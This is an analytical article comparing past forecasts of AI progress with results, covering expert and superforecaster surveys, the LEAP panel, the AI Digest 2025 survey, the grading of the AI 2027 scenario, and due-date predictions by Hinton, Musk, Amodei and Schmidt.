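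Mathematics produced the largest errors. In 2016 the median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. Todd recounts that researchers in the December 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. Each of the seven Millennium problems carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, but mathematicians may take years to validate the result. A second claim came in November, when Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had cut its proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If either result stands, the forecast was nearly 30 years too late.

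Most of the forecasts in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues are not yet due. Respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model by 2028. AI can probably do both already, given how much programming the models of 2026 can do by themselves.

### Superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. The table shows the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

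| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems for school pupils) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. According to Gizmodo, even the experts had not expected the Olympiad gold until 2030. The experts had given that result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplying this ratio by those for the other three tests gives about 65 to one, but that greatly exaggerates the experts' advantage, because all four results largely reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected.

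The experts may also have been right about AI partly because specialists are enthusiastic about their own subject. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts were more hopeful than the superforecasters on both subjects but more accurate only on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either did no better than a simple rule that continued the existing trend.

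The LEAP panel made a similar mistake about time horizons four years later. When its survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result exceeded the public's median forecast and covered more than four-fifths of the growth the experts expected, with almost eight months left in the year.

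Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December would mean doubling about every seven months, roughly the average since 2019. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours. The panelists' medians thus implied a return to the older, slower trend.

LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming problems, did worse. Todd, a LEAP panelist, predicted that AI would score 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters or the public. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

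Forecasters on Metaculus also underestimated progress on benchmarks in a tournament with cash prizes, according to an Open Philanthropy analysis that nobody else had thoroughly checked.

### Forecasts for 2025

The best test of people who expect AI to advance quickly comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Epoch AI analysed the results.

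| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
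| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were nearly perfect, although the FrontierMath forecast benefited from news released while the survey was open. During that time, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this score already beat the median forecast of those who had answered before the announcement. People who answered later had far less of the year's progress left to predict.

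Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. An accurate forecast for 2025 is therefore very little reason to favor a near date over a later one. Only a tenth of respondents expected the milestone after 2040, so the comparison can't show how accurate people who expect it to take a century would have been.

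Even this group underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, whereas it actually grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers from its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and both ratings rose. They gave only 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, mainly because they hadn't expected AI to be of much use to people with only basic training, but that rating rose too.

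Epoch AI distinguishes these real-world effects, which respondents forecast unevenly, from benchmark scores, which they forecast well. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a test score because customers pay for AI only if they expect it to help them, but revenue doesn't show how many workers AI could replace.

### Todd's comparison of the groups

In an October 2026 comparison, Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that things leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

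Much of the error in his own forecasts came from two habits. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends, and the fast one continued. He also measured progress at low benchmark scores in percentage points instead of doublings. A rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but counting it as two points makes the next rise seem likely to be small too. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

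His choice of questions favours the conclusion that people underestimated AI. Most concern mathematics, programming or revenue, where AI has advanced fastest. LEAP wrote many of them before the results were known, but he chose which to discuss. On one question closer to ordinary work, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. That is also an underestimate, though assisting with a task is far from replacing the person who does it.

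Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. This doesn't change his ranking, because the groups largely agreed. But people would have appeared to underestimate AI progress much less if the comparison had included more questions about jobs, robots or productivity.

The good score for company leaders is also harder to check than the others, because it depends on which of their statements the scorer picks. The rule of thumb also doesn't show how to adjust a longer forecast. A forecast of "two years" means two to three years if delays add at most a year, but two to six if they can triple the wait.

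### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project grades its *AI 2027* scenario by comparing how far events have moved through the story with how much time has passed. Its grading of the predictions for 2025 put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues said that if METR was right about Anthropic, the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

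Counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, a pace of 75% would have put the world at the story's April 2026 in August 2026, four months behind. Being five months ahead in November 2026 means reaching the story's April 2027. That is 24 months of events in 19 months, a pace of about 125%.

The August figure summarizes many measures, and some were well ahead of the average. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Public concern about AI was far behind and was the authors' biggest error, though it is a poor measure of how fast the technology is improving. Since the first grading, the authors had also dropped predictions for 2025 benchmarks and computing power that were no longer current. The rise from 65% to 70–90% is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up.

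But the difference in measures doesn't fully explain the change. In August, AI's contribution to the speed of research was among the measures furthest behind the scenario, and by November a closely related measure was ahead of it. AI's contribution can hardly have grown that much in three months, so most of the change must have come from the authors' new estimate. Either the August grade for research speed was much too low or METR's estimate is too high.

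Naam's figures from inside OpenAI, which put the length of real research tasks AI can complete well below the scenario's, could be right in either case, because AI can make researchers much faster by writing code and running experiments while still failing at long projects of its own. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet, by itself, make the most important contributions to training a model.

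The events in AI 2027 have a mixed record. Its authors consider the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", very accurate. In the mid-2026 section, China's government merges the country's AI projects, which doesn't seem to have happened. The scenario put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. Its authors think the real gap is about four months by one measure, and perhaps more in practice.

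The forecasters are grading their own predictions, though they publish their misses. In August they calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if events continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Zvi warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small errors about how fast an exponential accelerates can lead to large errors about dates.

### Technologists' predictions that have fallen due

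Individual technologists have made bolder claims than any panel, and several have passed their deadlines.

| Speaker | Claim | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | 2021 or 2026 | Wrong about the job, partly right about reading scans |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road next year | End of 2020 | Wrong |
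| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single person | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong for most companies, right at Anthropic by his account |
| Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | Major progress by AI in mathematics | No exact deadline here | Right |

Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. AI programs now match radiologists at reading some kinds of scan, but the United States employs more radiologists than it did in 2016. Besides reading scans, radiologists decide which scans a patient needs, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. In 2025 Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

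Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than every human in 2025 failed by a wide margin on ordinary work. At the end of that year, the best models could complete software tasks of only about half an hour with 80% success. A few weeks later, he made the same prediction for 2026 or 2027.

Whether Amodei's prediction came true depends on whose code one counts. People still wrote most of the world's new code in September 2025. He told Patel in early 2026 that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and for many of its customers, and complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers. The distinction between writing code and replacing engineers is fair, and it matters to anyone using his forecast to estimate when the profession will end. He had also said that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year, which had not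 happened across the industry by March 2026.

Schmidt, who used to run Google, made the forecast that has most clearly proved correct. Todd names him as one of the few people who foresaw what AI would do in mathematics, a forecast Gary Marcus had dismissed as "pure fantasy". Sceptics' forecasts of "never" or "not soon" can also be checked against events, although people are less likely to do so.

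The forecasts in the table that came true were about skills, and every claim that would have put a whole occupation out of work failed. Amodei made a more direct forecast about jobs in May 2025, when he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Because he said "could", he would not strictly be wrong if the jobs remained, but government job counts should show by 2030 whether half of them have gone.
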